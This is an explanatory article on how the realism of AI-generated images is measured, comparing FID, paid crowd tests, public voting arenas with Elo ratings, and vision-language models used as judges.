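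The main problem seems to be Inception-V3. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture affected FID most, and in portraits these were typically not part of the face. They then kept the formula but replaced Inception-V3 with other networks, most of which were trained on images without category labels. DINOv2, CLIP ViT-L/14 and MAE matched human judgements much better, as did DreamSim except on ImageNet. SwAV and a smaller version of CLIP, which earlier papers had proposed as replacements, did poorly. Using a different distance formula hardly changed the rankings, so the choice of network matters more.

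Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 partly because it matched the human judgements in their study, so a stricter test of that match would use different generators and raters.

Smaller comparisons also found disagreement. The four generators that Otani and colleagues tested on COCO captions came out in this order:

| Generator | FID | Place by FID | Place by human fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
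| CogView2 | 29.57 | 1 | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 32.19 | 2 | 1 |
| LAFITE | 34.46 | 3 | 4 |
| GLIDE | 39.80 | 4 | 2 |

In the HYPE tests on faces, the rank correlation between FID and the error rate was −0.03. Perfect agreement would have been −1, because a lower FID is better. The tests compared only six sets of images, too few to rule out a strong correlation.

Measures that score individual pictures can fail too. *AbsoluteDegradation* used four automatic measures of image quality to compare an older and a new method of training film-restoration models. For RVRT, which the researchers lacked the resources to train fully, the older method did better on all four measures on the study's own films, but raters preferred the new method in 59.8% of trials. For the other five models, the new method did better both on the measures and with raters. The measures were still a poor guide to how strongly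 raters preferred the new method, since RTN improved on all four but won only 54.2% of the votes.

FID remains useful for measuring variety, which a paid forced-choice test barely measures, and it is cheap enough to run throughout a model's development. But it can change because of differences nobody would notice. Shrinking the original face photographs with a different standard filter changed one generator's FID by 1.0, when the scores of the five best face generators were all within 1.35 of each other. A paid test shows whether people see a difference, and it can be used on a single picture.

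### Could the crowd be wrong?

Stein and colleagues take human judgement as the "ground truth" for realism. Otani and colleagues also treat FID's disagreement with people as a flaw in FID. This argument is partly circular, because any mistake that most raters share would look like another failure of FID.

Whether the crowd's error rate measures realism depends on how realism is defined. Kamali and colleagues call an image realistic if people cannot tell it from a photograph. The error rate measures this directly, though a study may use the wrong participants or show the images too briefly. Theis proposes that a realistic image is one that could plausibly belong to a given collection, and the crowd can be wrong about that. For example, people took StyleGAN2's White faces for real more often than they did photographs, although a program could tell the two apart.

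Whether an answer can be marked right or wrong depends on the type of test. Stein and colleagues could mark each answer because they knew where every image came from. The scores that Otani and colleagues collected were opinions, as are votes in a model-versus-model test.

Stein and colleagues did check three ways in which the crowd could have misled them:

- People might have favoured generators that produce a few excellent images over and over. But GigaGAN's images were less varied within each category than those of most diffusion models, and it still had a better FID than most of them.
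- People might have mistaken unusual pictures for fakes, which would penalise varied generators. But raters did not reject rare photographs more often than common ones.
- The generators that fooled people might have been copying their training images. The researchers found many copies on CIFAR10 but no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on the other three collections.

In the study of restored film, people from Prolific and people the researchers invited gave closely matching results. Zhang and colleagues' trained laboratory recruits ranked five video generators in the same order as crowd workers, though both groups had learned from the same examples. Experts differ more from the crowd. Salimans and colleagues and the trained super-recognisers spotted more fakes than ordinary raters, but neither comparison shows whether experts would rank generators differently.

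Repeating a study with new people reduces the role of chance but would not expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Raters' answers also depend on what else they see. Stein and colleagues drew the real photographs for all 11 ImageNet tests from the same pool of 2,000. Raters mistook 14.5% of the photographs for fakes when the generated images came from StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% when they came from the guided version of DiT-XL-2. Convincing fakes apparently make people doubt real photographs, so the error rate measures how confusing the whole set of images is.

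### Public voting sites

The largest collections of votes now come from websites where the public compares generators for free. On Arena, visitors choose between two unlabelled images that different models made from the same prompt, according to CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*. The site had collected 4.3 million votes on 51 image models by spring 2026. A similar site, Artificial Analysis, opened its image arena in 2024 and offered visitors a personal ranking after 30 votes. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* puts the two sites' combined total at over 28 million votes, including those on image editing and video.

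The sites turn votes into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. A model rated D points above its opponent should win this share of the votes:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In February 2026, GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's image ranking with 1248 points, and a version of Gemini 3 Pro Image was second with 1237. Under the rating formula, that gap means the leader would win only 51.6% of the votes between the two. Against Grok Imagine, in fourth place with 1174, the leader would win about 60%. Each of the top two ratings was based on over 41,000 votes and had a margin of error of five points. Few paid studies could afford enough votes to be that precise.

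However, the votes do not measure realism specifically. When Artificial Analysis launched its arena, visitors chose the image that better reflected the prompt, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. A picture that looked like a painting could win by including every object in the prompt. Arena has analysed more than four million of its users' prompts, which range from fantasy art to posters and logos, and looking like a photograph is no advantage for a logo.

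The choice of prompts is a known weakness, and collecting more votes does not correct it. Arena acknowledges that vague or malformed prompts can distort its rankings and that a single overall ranking is no longer enough, so it has introduced rankings by category. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) also criticise open voting platforms for topic bias, since the users who submit prompts favour some subjects over others.

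Developers can also tune a model to please voters. In April 2025, Arena's operators disclosed that Meta had entered a version of its language model Llama 4 "customized" to "optimize for human preference" without making this clear enough. The operators promised to tighten their rules in the same statement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces. A developer could similarly tune an image model towards the glossy look that voters may like and that can make a picture seem artificial.

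Voting sites compare dozens of models and show which ones people who use generators prefer, on subjects those people chose themselves. Researchers who run a paid test can ask about realism alone, fix the prompts and viewing time, screen the raters and include real photographs. A voting site that doesn't include real photographs cannot measure a fooling rate.

### AI models as judges

Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, are the other main substitute for paid raters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 of them a test that 1,667 unpaid adults had already taken, which shows one portrait at a time. The portraits were photographs and versions of the same faces made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The models saw four labelled examples and then judged 198 portraits.

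| Judge | Photographs identified | ChatGPT-4o portraits identified | Imagen 3 portraits identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 80.3% | 93.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 9.1% | 27.3% |

The first figure for GPT-5.6 Sol and the last for Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the others. With photographs and generated portraits weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Some models may have had an advantage because their training data could have included the photographs and the labelled test images, which were publicly available.

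Fifteen of the 19 models, like people, identified fewer of the ChatGPT-4o portraits than of the Imagen 3 portraits. This agreement supports the crowd's verdict because the models do not have human vision, although they did learn from material that people produced.

The models are much less reliable for estimating fooling rates. The ChatGPT-4o portraits would have a fooling rate of 91% with Llama 4 Maverick as the judge and 3% with Claude Opus 4.8, mostly because the first tends to answer "real" and the second "AI". People as a group had almost no such bias. Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different examples, and on average a model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the portraits. Some of these changes were random variation between runs.

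A perfect detector would be a poor judge of how real a picture looks to people. Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait, so we can't tell from its answers that ChatGPT-4o's portraits were more convincing. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* (2025) treats detection and perceived realism as separate tasks, and uses features from vision-language models to predict how real an image looks to people rather than where it came from.

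Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues tested whether a model's scores match people's. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated images from 14 generators on four criteria. The criterion closest to realism was freedom from artefacts such as extra limbs, warped edges and gibberish text. On this criterion, the rank correlation between one person's scores and the average of the other two was 0.64, while Gemini's correlation with people was 0.59. Gemini was also too lenient by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. On the other three criteria, including aesthetic quality and relevance to the prompt, Gemini matched people better than they matched each other.

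For pictures made from text alone, the correlation between Gemini's overall scores and people's was between 0.70 and 0.81 for nine generators, but 0.39 for the best one, GPT-Image-1. Nearly all of GPT-Image-1's pictures got high marks, which left little difference to detect, and people also agreed less with each other about them. A judge that works well on mediocre pictures may therefore be much less useful for choosing between two excellent ones.

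The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini assess the realism of edited photographs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between Claude and GPT-4o was 0.69, but their agreement with Gemini was only 0.37 to 0.45. All three pairs agreed less about genuine photographs.

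AI judges may agree with each other but not with people. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of the social values that pictures convey, AI judges agreed with each other 74% of the time, compared with 54% for people. But most people saw no difference in 30 of the 60 pairs, while most of the AI judges did so in only five. By contrast, the AI judge in *GenArena* declared too many ties. Researchers who want to use an AI judge therefore need to compare its answers with people's on the same question and the same kind of picture.

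Reward models are programs trained on people's votes to predict which image people will prefer. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues note that well-known ones such as ImageReward emphasise aesthetics and subjective preference. A high reward score is therefore weak evidence of realism, as is a high rating on a voting site, for the same reason.

AI judges can score every image a generator produces, and the best ones detect traces that most people miss, but they cannot yet reproduce the judgements of a particular audience. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, adults in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and those in their sixties 65.9%. When the researchers told four models to answer like a typical person of one age or the other, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points, and one model was slightly more accurate when told to answer as a sixty-year-old.
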